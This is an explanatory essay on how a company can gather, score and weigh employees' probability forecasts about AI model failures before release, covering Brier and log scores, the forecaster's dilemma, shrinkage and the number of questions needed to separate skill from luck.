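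Suppose five people at Carla's company answer her second question, whether the full-size model will misstate a tool's output in at least 4% of test tasks. Carla says 60%, Ana 40%, Ben 5%, and two colleagues 10% and 15%, for an average of 26%. In the discussion, Ben points out that most of the test's tools return a single line, which is hard to get wrong. Ana has noticed that the new model makes more mistakes when a tool returns nothing. One colleague had thought that rounding a number counted as misstating it. In the second round, Carla says 45%, Ana 30%, Ben 10%, and the others 10% and 20%, for an average of 23%.

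The discussion serves the same purpose as Anthropic's follow-up conversations, but it includes people with low estimates, and nobody has to give their revised estimate in front of a manager. Answering alone first is important because people may otherwise shift their estimates towards that of whoever speaks first or is most senior. The company should keep both rounds of estimates, because the first shows what each person knew independently and the second shows who makes good use of what others know.

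The evidence for this approach is encouraging. Discussion helped in Burgman's workshops, and it also helped in the IDEA study, which put 76 experts in eight groups to predict 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages almost always beat the individuals, and discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the answers further. But a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from having a second try, and a company's staff have more at stake than volunteers predicting the state of a reef.

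People should be able to enter any percentage, including those below 1%. Suppose an incident would cost the company $500 million, and another week of testing would prevent it for $2 million. The testing is worth paying for if the chance of an incident is 1%, because the expected loss is $5 million, but not if the chance is 0.1%, because the expected loss is then $500,000. Few people can easily judge such small percentages, so the form could also show each answer as odds, such as 1 in 1,000.

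The system should record the time of every forecast and never overwrite an old one. Ana put the risk of a stolen file at 70% before the release. If she had moved to 95% in April, after the customer's report, the new forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.0025 instead of 0.09, but it would have come too late to help the people deciding whether to ship. Updates are worth collecting because they show who responds sensibly to news, but the company has to decide in advance which forecast it will score. For ranking warnings, that should be each person's latest forecast before the company made its decision.

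Each forecast needs a sentence or two of explanation. "The model makes more mistakes when a tool returns nothing" gives the test team something to check and later helps show whether Ana was right for the reason she gave. A longer form would probably lead busy people to stop answering.

The company also needs a rule for skipped questions, and it must never count a blank as a "no." People shouldn't have to guess about things far outside their field, but they could also protect their scores by answering only easy questions. One solution is to fill each gap with the median of everyone else's forecasts and mark it as filled, so that skipping neither helps nor hurts a person compared with the group.

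To build track records, the company has to link each forecast to the person who made it, but an engineer may hesitate to forecast a 40% chance of disaster in a project that their own manager runs. The company can give each person a pseudonym and let someone outside the chain of command, or an outside firm, hold the list of names. Managers would see that K7 gave 40% and has a strong record, without learning that K7 is Ana. They can send K7 questions through the person who holds the list.

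Pseudonyms protect forecasters less in a small team, where a written reason may identify its author. An open discussion reveals even more about who made which forecast, so the group could hold it in writing, under the pseudonyms. Even with pseudonyms, people may exaggerate to gain influence.

### Scoring old messages

A company that starts recording forecasts today will wait a year or more for useful track records. It may be tempted to build them sooner by searching old emails and chat messages for people who predicted past problems.

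Few of those messages will contain a probability or a date. Somebody has to decide afterwards whether "I'm nervous about this launch" meant 10% or 60%, and by then they know how the launch went. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. If people misremember their own numbers this way, they are unlikely to be impartial when they assign numbers to a colleague's words.

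Selection bias is a worse problem. Suppose an engineer objected to 20 of last year's 25 launches, and two of those 20 went badly. Anyone who starts from the two failures and looks for warnings will find that the engineer predicted both. They will miss the engineer's 18 false alarms and the colleague who privately worried about only three launches, including both failures.

In the first weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported several cases in which the model seemed to have made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledged that it had introduced some selection bias by concentrating on the positive claims. A proper check would also have looked for contributions that nobody had noticed.

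A fairer method would start from a random sample of past decisions, gather everything that staff wrote about them beforehand, and remove the names. Two people who don't know the outcomes would then independently assign a probability to each message. This would still miss warnings that people gave in person and messages they deleted. The results might help the organization choose whom to invite to the first round of forecasting, but they are too unreliable to justify giving anyone's warnings more weight.

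### Forecasts in court

Written forecasts also create a legal risk. In the United States, each side in a civil lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and a database of staff forecasts would be an obvious one to request. If the customer whose file was stolen sued, Ana's 70% forecast would help show that the company knew of the danger and shipped anyway, and even Ben's 20% would look bad to a jury.

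Pseudonyms might not help, since a court could order the company to hand over the list of names. Some communications with lawyers stay confidential, but that protection is unlikely to cover forecasts a company collects for everyday release decisions. Once a company expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant records can bring penalties.

Avoiding written forecasts wouldn't remove the risk, because staff would express the same worries in emails and chat messages, often in more dramatic language. A company that asked for forecasts, set a threshold in advance and delayed releases whose forecasts exceeded it could use the records to show that it had taken care. A company that collected high forecasts and ignored them would be in a much worse position.

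Staff who expect a lawyer to read their forecasts may give lower numbers than they believe and write reasons that reveal nothing. Before asking for any forecasts, the company should agree with its lawyers on how long to keep them and who can see them. The lawyers may prefer to delete everything after a few months, but a track record can take years to build.

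## Scoring the forecasts

Suppose Carla's company has kept four people's forecasts on the same 40 questions, each about something that might go wrong with a model. Four of the 40 events happened. An alarmist said 60% every time, and a skeptic said 2% every time. A third person always gave the base rate of 10%, which took some luck because nobody knows the exact rate in advance. The fourth, a discriminating forecaster, gave 50% to six events, three of which happened, and 3% to the other 34, one of which happened.

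| Forecaster | Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 0.340 | −35.0 |
| Skeptic | 0.096 | −16.4 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 0.090 | −13.0 |
| Discriminating forecaster | 0.062 | −8.7 |

The alarmist's Brier score is (4 × 0.4² + 36 × 0.6²) / 40 = 0.34, and the total log score is 4 ln(0.6) + 36 ln(0.4) = −35.0. The four people rank in the same order on both scores.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a bet that makes the log scores easier to understand. On each question, a gambler splits all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the forecast, at even odds. With $100 and a forecast of 80%, the gambler puts $80 on "yes" and $20 on "no", and ends up with $160 if the answer is yes or $40 if it is no. After all 40 questions, a gambler who followed the discriminating forecaster would have about 76 times as much money as one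 who followed the base rate.

That sounds decisive, but four events are very few, and how many questions it takes to rule out luck is a separate problem.

### Three parts of a Brier score

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated and beats two colleagues, but could never have told the company which of the 40 worries to act on. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to make this visible by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

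Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, the company sorts a person's forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability, and counts how often the event happened in each group. Then:

- calibration error = average of (stated probability − frequency in the group)²
- discrimination = average of (frequency in the group − base rate)²
- uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate)

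Each average covers all 40 questions, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Meteorologists usually call the first two parts reliability and resolution.

Uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for everyone, because everyone answered the same questions. The discriminating forecaster gave a 50% probability to each of six events, half of which happened, and 3% to each of 34 events, one of which happened (2.9%), so the calibration error is almost zero. Discrimination is (6 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 34 × (0.029 − 0.1)²) / 40 = 0.028.

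| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 0.250 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.340 |
| Skeptic | 0.006 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Discriminating forecaster | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.062 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to understand the parts of the score. If the company replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group and rescores everyone, the improvement equals the calibration error. The alarmist's 60% becomes 10%, and the score drops from 0.34 to 0.09. The skeptic's 2% also becomes 10%. The alarmist, the skeptic and the base-rate forecaster now all give the same forecast, and none of them helps anyone choose between models.

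A badly calibrated forecaster can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose the discriminating forecaster had timidly given 25% to the six suspicious questions and 8% to the rest. The calibration error would rise to 0.012, but the Brier score would be 0.073, still better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.090. Three of the four events would still be among the six questions the forecaster rated most dangerous.

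The split is unreliable when people use many different percentages. If someone gives a different number for each of the 40 questions, every group contains one question and has a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so that person gets a perfect discrimination score. The usual remedy is to group nearby forecasts together. With 40 questions, the data can probably support at most two or three broad groups.

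### The forecaster's dilemma

After an incident, people tend to ask who saw it coming. If the company scores its panel on only the four events that happened, the alarmist gets the best Brier score, 0.16. The discriminating forecaster gets 0.42, the base-rate forecaster 0.81 and the skeptic 0.96. Someone who had predicted disaster with certainty all 40 times would get a perfect score of 0.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and used a simulation to show how badly it can mislead. They compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything that could be known about each outcome, with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

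The same reversal appears in real data. Of four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011, one scored best over the whole period but did worse than the simple baseline model on the most extreme tenth of quarters. The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts the extreme cases too, but few people would consider AI incidents that predictable.

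A forecaster who understands how the company checks forecasts can exploit the method. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of a shop where strawberries sell out by midday and the staff then ask whether anyone had predicted it. If nobody checks forecasts on ordinary days, a forecaster can exaggerate demand without penalty.

A milder version of the same mistake is to score every question but count the disasters more heavily. Suppose the company multiplies a person's Brier score by ten whenever the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is *q* then gets the best expected score by reporting

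*p* = 10*q* / (10*q* + 1 − *q*)

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 53%. The company has made a proper scoring rule improper by weighting it by outcome. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Gneiting and Ranjan, who showed that such weighting makes any proper score improper.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge only by the 36 questions where nothing happened. The skeptic has a nearly perfect score of 0.0004 on those. Managers will want to listen to the skeptic if they mainly remember false alarms, or to the alarmist if they mainly remember the last disaster.

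The remedy is to score every question. Managers who want to look at a subset can safely select it by what people forecast, rather than by what happened. For example, four of the 40 events that the alarmist gave a 60% chance happened, as did three of the six that the discriminating forecaster gave a 50% chance.

### People who called it right

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found the forecaster's dilemma among professional economists. Their paper *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments, and a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which economists forecast interest rates and inflation. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* says they studied three years of quarterly forecasts. People who did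 well on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell (2013) describes another economist, Sung Won Sohn, in the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Sohn was one of the few to predict a jump in inflation, and he credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

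People who often make extreme predictions, like the engineer who objected to 20 of 25 launches, have more spectacular successes and also more bad misses.

Denrell says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, which may be too strong a claim for a company's staff. The economists were forecasting things that are hard to predict, and they gave single numbers, so nobody could tell a confident prediction from a long shot. An engineer, however, may have seen a flaw that nobody else has. In the panel, the discriminating forecaster flagged three of the four events and also has the best overall score. A striking success is a good reason to look up the rest of a person's forecasts before promoting that person.

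### What a forecast is worth to the person deciding

A company collects forecasts to make decisions, so it should check whether better scores go with better decisions. The standard tool is the *cost-loss rule*, under which a company acts when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Above that threshold, acting costs less than the average loss from doing nothing, which is the probability times the loss. Tammet and colleagues apply the rule to AI-written answers that a person can review before release. If a review costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should be reviewed. If a review costs two-fifths as much, the same answer should be released without review.

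The rule also shows what a company's existing threshold implies. Ana's company holds a release for another month whenever the pooled forecast tops 20%, which makes sense if the delay costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent. If a $10 million delay would prevent a $500 million loss, the threshold should be 2%. If it would prevent only half of that loss, the threshold should be 4%.

Suppose each precaution costs $1 million and fully prevents the loss. The next table gives the total cost, in millions of dollars, of following each panel member on all 40 questions. Someone who knew the future would spend $4 million.

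| Forecaster | Loss of $5m (threshold 20%) | Loss of $20m (threshold 5%) | Loss of $50m (threshold 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Skeptic | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Discriminating forecaster | 11 | 26 | 40 |

When the threshold is 20%, the discriminating forecaster is clearly the best person to follow, because the company takes six precautions and suffers one loss. When the threshold is 2%, the skeptic's forecasts never exceed it, so a company that follows the skeptic suffers all four losses and pays $200 million, five times the cost of following the alarmist. Yet the skeptic has far better Brier and log scores than the alarmist.

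The discriminating forecaster's skill also has no value to the company at that threshold, because 3% is above 2% and the company takes every precaution anyway. To save money there, the company would need someone who can correctly identify which questions deserve less than 2%, which is a different skill from distinguishing 3% from 50%.

### Why the Brier score says little about small risks

The cost-loss rule also explains what the Brier score measures. Let the loss be 1 and the cost of acting be *c*. An unnecessary precaution wastes *c*. A missed event wastes 1 − *c*, since preventing it would have cost *c* anyway. Now average the waste over every possible *c* from 0 to 1. A forecast of *p* leads to a precaution whenever *c* is below *p*, so the average waste is

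if the event does not happen: ∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*² / 2

if the event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)² / 2

The Brier score is exactly twice the average waste across all possible thresholds, with every threshold counting equally. Thresholds below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range, but a company worried about very damaging accidents may make most of its decisions there.

If the company instead weights each threshold by 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)), the same calculation produces the log score with its sign reversed. That weight is 51 at a threshold of 2% and 4 at a threshold of 50%.

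Suppose an event has a true probability of 3%. Ana forecasts 3% and Ben forecasts 0.5%. If the organization delays when a forecast is above 2%, Ana's forecast leads to a delay and Ben's doesn't. But Ben's expected Brier score is worse than Ana's by only 0.025², or about 0.0006. He would get the same expected penalty for forecasting 52.5% when the true probability was 50%, an error that would rarely change a decision. With the log score, the expected penalty for his error on the 3% event is about 23 times the penalty for the error near 50%.

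The Brier score can favor the more dangerous of two errors. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, consider an event with a true probability of 0.1%. One model had estimated roughly this probability for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there killed 309 people. On average, a forecaster who calls such an event impossible gets a better Brier score than one whose forecast is more than double the true probability, such as 0.3%.

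*The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding from examples like this that nobody should trust the Brier score to choose between forecasts, because an accurate forecast still gets the best expected score. But at these probabilities its advantage is so small that a few questions elsewhere in the record can easily outweigh it.

### Choosing a score for small risks

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also prefers it for a rare event such as drought in Britain. In the panel, for example, if the skeptic had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the skeptic's Brier score would have risen only from 0.096 to 0.100, but the total log score would have fallen from −16.4 to −36.8, below even the alarmist's.

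However, a single forecast of 0% can ruin a whole record. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum probability, or floor. Tammet and colleagues treat any probability below one in a million as one in a million. For staff forecasts, a floor of 0.1% would be more sensible, because no single answer could then score below −6.9. But the score would no longer distinguish between 0.1% and anything smaller, so the floor has to be lower than any threshold the company might use.

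Another option is to score people only on the thresholds that matter to the company. A single threshold is too crude. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that a score based on one threshold is proper but can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it. If the threshold is 2%, forecasts of 3% and 60% earn the same score.

A *threshold-weighted score* can cover a range instead. For thresholds between 1% and 10%, weighted equally, the average waste per question is 2.6% of the loss for the discriminating forecaster, 5.0% for both the alarmist and the base-rate forecaster, and 8.5% for the skeptic. The skeptic now comes last, which seems right for a company facing large losses. But the alarmist ties with the base-rate forecaster because differences between forecasts above 10% don't affect the score. Forecasters would therefore have no incentive to distinguish 10% from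 60%, and the company might need that distinction for another decision.

Statisticians also use threshold weighting for forecasts of quantities, such as how many customers will lose a file. Each forecaster gives a probability for every possible number, and the score puts the weight on large outcomes, say more than a thousand customers. Lerch and colleagues found that these scores ranked their extremist forecaster last, which scoring only the extreme cases had not done. But the weighted scores weren't consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was better. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports more favorable simulations, in which weighted scores still detected differences between forecasts as the threshold rose.

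No choice of score can make up for a lack of events. Lerch and colleagues point out that if no outcome reaches the region that the score emphasizes, the best score goes to whoever gave that region the lowest probability. The same happens with yes-or-no questions. If 40 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 45% chance that none will, and then a person who said 0% every time would get a perfect score by any of these methods.

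For a company that faces large losses, the log score with a floor is probably the best official score because it covers every threshold and gives extra weight to the low ones. The company can still show forecasters the three parts of their Brier scores, which are easier to learn from, and use a cost table like the one above to check that it isn't about to favor someone like the skeptic. It should announce the official score and the floor before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise, forecasters will argue for whichever score makes them look best.

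### People who answered different questions

Everyone on the panel answered the same 40 questions, but real staff won't. Suppose Ana mostly forecasts rare failures that happen 2% of the time, while Ben forecasts test results that come out yes 40% of the time. If each states the base rate, Ana's Brier score will be about 0.02 and Ben's 0.24. The difference comes entirely from the uncertainty part of the score and doesn't reflect either forecaster's skill.

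The simplest correction is to subtract the average score of colleagues who answered the same question from each person's own score. A person's forecast doesn't affect their colleagues' scores, so they still expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

Other ways of comparing forecasters are less reliable. Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters effectively bet against one another and the winners share the pot. If the event happens, each forecaster scores their own probability divided by the group's average probability, minus 1. If it doesn't, the same formula uses the probabilities that it wouldn't happen. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper with more than two forecasters.

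Suppose Ana correctly believes that an event has a 10% chance, and four colleagues all say 20%. She can expect to earn about 0.04 by saying 10% and 0.07 by saying 0%. The score rewards dismissing the danger completely when the group is too worried, and exaggerating it when the group is too calm. A company could easily create a similar scoring rule by accident, for instance by dividing a fixed bonus in proportion to the probability each person assigned to what actually happened.

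Comparison with colleagues has its own weakness because the result depends on who the colleagues are. Beating the average is harder on a question that only specialists answer. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the company has to choose a demanding one. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures against two baselines, the long-run average and a forecast that also used the previous summer's temperature. The second does better because Europe has been warming. Switching to it cut the forecasts' apparent resolution almost in half, from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. For an AI company, last year's incident rate may be a similarly weak baseline if its models are changing quickly. The previous model's rate of misbehavior, which was hard to beat in OpenAI's tests, is more demanding.

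### People who answered at different times

Forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how to allow for this, using data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Researchers typically average a person's Brier score over the days when that person had a forecast in place, so people can improve their scores by waiting to forecast.

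Suppose a question is open for ten days. Carla says 70% on the first day and never changes her forecast. Ben waits until the ninth day, when some test results are in, and says 90%. The event happens. By the usual method, where lower is better, Carla scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.01, although he said nothing for most of the period.

One correction is to fill Ben's empty days with the group's average score for those days. Schuler and colleagues object that he can still gain by waiting, because the group's forecasts improve as news arrives. Another correction is to treat each empty day as a forecast of 50%, which raises Ben's score to 0.20. Schuler and colleagues recommend doing this and also giving later days more weight, since mistakes are less excusable when more is known. If the weight rises steadily from 1 on the first day to 10 on the last, Ben scores 0.17 and Carla still scores 0.09.

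In simulations, scores that took timing into account were better than the usual score at identifying which forecasters had the most foresight. The researchers who ran the simulations also point out that their preferred score gives superforecasters better results than other scores do, but this is weaker evidence because superforecasters earned the title through their ordinary Brier scores. The choice of score can change what researchers conclude. Earlier studies found that training in probability and working in teams made people more accurate, but by the new measure, neither may improve foresight.

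Giving the most weight to the last few days suits a tournament better than a company deciding whether to release a model. Schuler and colleagues argue that a person who is right early and wrong later was probably lucky at first. But the company has to decide with the forecasts it has at the time. If it scores the last forecast each person made before the decision, Ben gains nothing by waiting until afterwards. If people can't update, it is fairest to compare each forecast with what colleagues were saying on the day it was made. Time weighting could still help with questions that stay open for months and aren't tied to a single decision, such as whether a released model will cause an incident.

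Treating a blank as 50% also works poorly for rare events. On the panel's questions, a person who left everything blank would score 0.25, far worse than the skeptic, though saying nothing is surely less harmful than false reassurance. The company could penalize blanks less by filling them with the median of everyone else's forecasts, or by counting the person's difference from their colleagues on that question as zero. In either case, it should average over all the questions it asked, including the skipped ones. Otherwise, someone who answers five questions well will outrank someone who does nearly as well on forty.

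There may be few questions that everyone answered, which makes it hard to compare people only on those, even though that might seem fairer. Serafini and colleagues describe this problem in earthquake forecasting, where some teams left parts of the map blank. A company, unlike the earthquake researchers, can ask everyone who wants a track record to answer the same ten questions before each release and leave the rest optional.

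## Telling skill from luck

On the forty questions at Carla's company, a gambler who followed the discriminating forecaster ended up with 76 times as much money as one who followed the base rate. But if one of the three events that the forecaster had rated 50% likely hadn't happened, the multiple would have been only about 8. Before giving anyone's warnings extra weight, the company needs to know whether accuracy lasts from one year to the next and how many questions it takes to detect it.

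### Does accuracy last?

If good scores were only luck, the best forecasters of one year would be average the next. The Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence tournaments, moved its top 2%, called superforecasters, into elite teams each year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept up their accuracy two years in a row. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of 60 superforecasters beat the accuracy goals that the sponsor had set for the fourth. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts consulted about the plan had disagreed sharply, and some had expected the winners to fall back toward the average.

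People usually quote two figures for this persistence: a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next, and the share of superforecasters who kept their status, about 70%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* traces both to a page of Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. The project's research papers also find that skill lasts. For example, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast 199 events over two years and called their skill "surprisingly consistent over time."

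The size of the correlation is less settled. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects several estimates, including those of Himmelstein and colleagues (2021) from a later tournament that the same agency sponsored. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a new estimate from the Good Judgment Project's data.

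| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, one year and the next | 0.65 | AI Impacts, citing the book |
| Same project, leaderboard ranks in adjacent seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Same project, adjacent seasons, active forecasters who explained their forecasts | 0.70 | Karvetski and colleagues |
| Same project, two random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
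| Later tournament, 326 volunteers, earlier and later questions | 0.36 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Later tournament, 547 paid online workers, earlier and later questions | 0.54 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |

The two highest figures probably overstate how well accuracy lasts. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions the person answered, so part of the 0.70 may show only that people who answer many questions tend to keep doing so. The 0.74 comes from halves that cover the same seasons, so it doesn't account for people changing over time. The volunteers' 0.36 is low partly because they answered an average of only about 14 questions, compared with 55 for the paid workers.

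Suppose a company picks two employees at random and notes which of them was more accurate this year. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between this year's scores and next year's is 0.4, the same person will be more accurate next year 63% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, it is 75%. Past accuracy is therefore informative, but a company that always backs the person with the better record should expect to be wrong in 25% to 37% of such comparisons.

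The superforecasters did better than these correlations predict. With a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again a year later, but 70% of superforecasters kept their status. Either it was easier to keep the title than to earn it, or something had made the superforecasters better. Working in elite teams may well have helped, since the project found in separate experiments that teamwork improves accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues suggested that the title itself may have helped too, and planned to test how ordinary forecasters would do if told they were promising. A company that ranks its staff but doesn't give its best forecasters good teammates and time to work should expect their scores to fall back somewhat toward the average.

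### How many questions it takes

Suppose Ana says 30% on every question and Ben says 10%, and that each event really has a 30% chance of happening. When an event happens, Ana's log score beats Ben's by ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10. When it doesn't, Ben's beats hers by ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25. On average, Ana gains

0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154 per question

Statisticians call this average gain the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true probability *q* and a rival's forecast *p*, it is

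*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The gain also has a meaning as evidence. Imagine that one of the two is right about the probabilities and that the company starts with even odds on which. Each event that happens is three times as likely if Ana is right, so it triples the odds in her favor. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 7/9. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so Ana's total lead in log score is the logarithm of the odds that she is the one who is right. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she needs a lead of ln(20), or about 3.0:

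questions needed = ln(20) / *D* = 3.0 / 0.154 ≈ 20

Twenty questions are enough on average, but there is only a 58% chance that Ana will have reached 20 to 1 by then, and an 11% chance that Ben will be ahead. For a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1, the company needs about 60 questions.

The number also rises steeply as the two forecasters get closer. If Ana is right at 30%, the average requirement is:

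| Ben's forecast | Ana's gain per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.154 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.028 | 106 |
| 25% | 0.0064 | 468 |

Halving the distance between two forecasters roughly quadruples the number of questions, or a little more. It also takes longer if neither is exactly right. If the true chance is 20%, midway between Ana's 30% and Ben's 10%, Ana still has a slight advantage, but the company needs about 160 questions to reach the same odds. (For events with a chance of 1% or less, the formula can demand more questions than a company will ever have.)

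Judging by these numbers, a company can probably identify its worst forecasters within about a year, but may never be able to rank the good ones. The Good Judgment Project had more data. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that an organizer with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and select the top 2%.

### When questions share a cause

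The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and in a company they often won't be. Carla's four questions about a new reward would probably come out the same way. A standard formula from survey research estimates how much such questions are worth. If a company asks *n* questions in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *r*, then

effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

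Ana's warnings received twice the weight of Ben's because she had a better average score over sixty questions. Suppose those questions covered six releases, with ten questions on each, and scores on questions about the same release had a correlation of 0.3. Dividing 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, shows that her average would carry about as much information as one from 16 independent questions.

Asking more questions about the same release soon stops helping to tell skill from luck. If the correlation between questions is 0.5, twenty of them give as much information as 1.9 independent questions, and a thousand give less than two independent ones would.

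A company should list the number of separate models and training runs behind a person's score, as well as the number of questions. It can use its own records to estimate how correlated the outcomes of questions about the same release are, by checking how much more often two such questions resolve the same way than two questions about different releases.

### The best of fifty

When a company scores fifty people, the top scorer has probably been lucky as well as good. If nobody can do better than the base rate, each person still has at most a 1 in 76 chance of building up a 76-to-1 lead over it, because a gambler betting against correct odds can't expect to gain. With fifty people, the chance that at least one of them builds up such a lead could be as high as 66%. The discriminating forecaster's record is therefore much weaker evidence of skill if the company found it by searching through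 everyone's.

The usual correction is *shrinkage*, which moves each score toward the group's average:

estimated skill = group average + reliability × (own score − group average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill:

reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Suppose people's true average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck over forty questions adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.03. Reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from skill, is then 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0009), or 0.31. The best of fifty people will typically appear to beat the average by 0.081, but the best estimate of that person's real advantage is 0.025. Even if all fifty were equally skilled, the top scorer would typically appear to beat the average by 0.067.

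People with short records need more shrinkage. With the same spread of skill, someone who has answered ten independent questions should keep only 10% of their apparent advantage, compared with 31% for 40 questions and 64% for 160. This stops a new employee from topping the ranking after five good answers.

To estimate reliability, the company can split each person's questions into two halves and check how closely the scores agree. Atanasov and Himmelstein got their 0.74 this way, with about 21 questions in each half. A standard formula for combining two halves gives a reliability of 0.85 for the full 43 questions. A company shouldn't assume the same reliability for its own records, since its questions may be fewer, rarer and more closely related. It should also put all the questions about a release in the same half. Otherwise, one lucky guess about a release will raise a person's score in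 both halves, and the company will mistake luck for skill.

The most convincing way to tell skill from luck is to choose people by their scores on one set of questions and then score them on the next set, as the Good Judgment Project did each year.

### Quicker signs of skill

A company that needs sixty independent questions may wait years for them, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that appear sooner. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of these signs in 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. The table shows how strongly each sign was associated with accuracy, and higher numbers are better. When a sign was based on forecasts, they measured accuracy on a different set of questions.

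| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the group's forecast | 0.60 |
| Agreement, using only first forecasts | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert | about 0 |

Before the outcome is known, the organizer can score each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the group's combined forecast. This works because the combined forecast is usually more accurate than most members' individual forecasts, so it can stand in for the outcome.

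Judging forecasters by how close they are to the consensus has a drawback for a company trying to find people who give good warnings, because an engineer who is alone in spotting a flaw will look like a bad forecaster until the flaw becomes apparent. Comparing early forecasts with a later consensus, which the method allows, would reduce the problem. Suppose that in January Ana puts the risk at 40%, Ben puts it at 5%, and most of their colleagues are near 10%. By April, more test results have arrived and the group has moved to 35%. Measured against the April figure, Ana's squared error is 0.0025 and Ben's is 0.09, so Ana gets credit for seeing the danger early. However, she would also get that credit if the group had moved only because she persuaded her colleagues.

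Testing forecasters is an even faster way to tell skill from luck. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explained 75% of the variance in people's accuracy at forecasting a wide variety of events. It measures abilities such as using base rates and revising a probability correctly in light of new evidence, and these helped predict accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as existing superforecasters.

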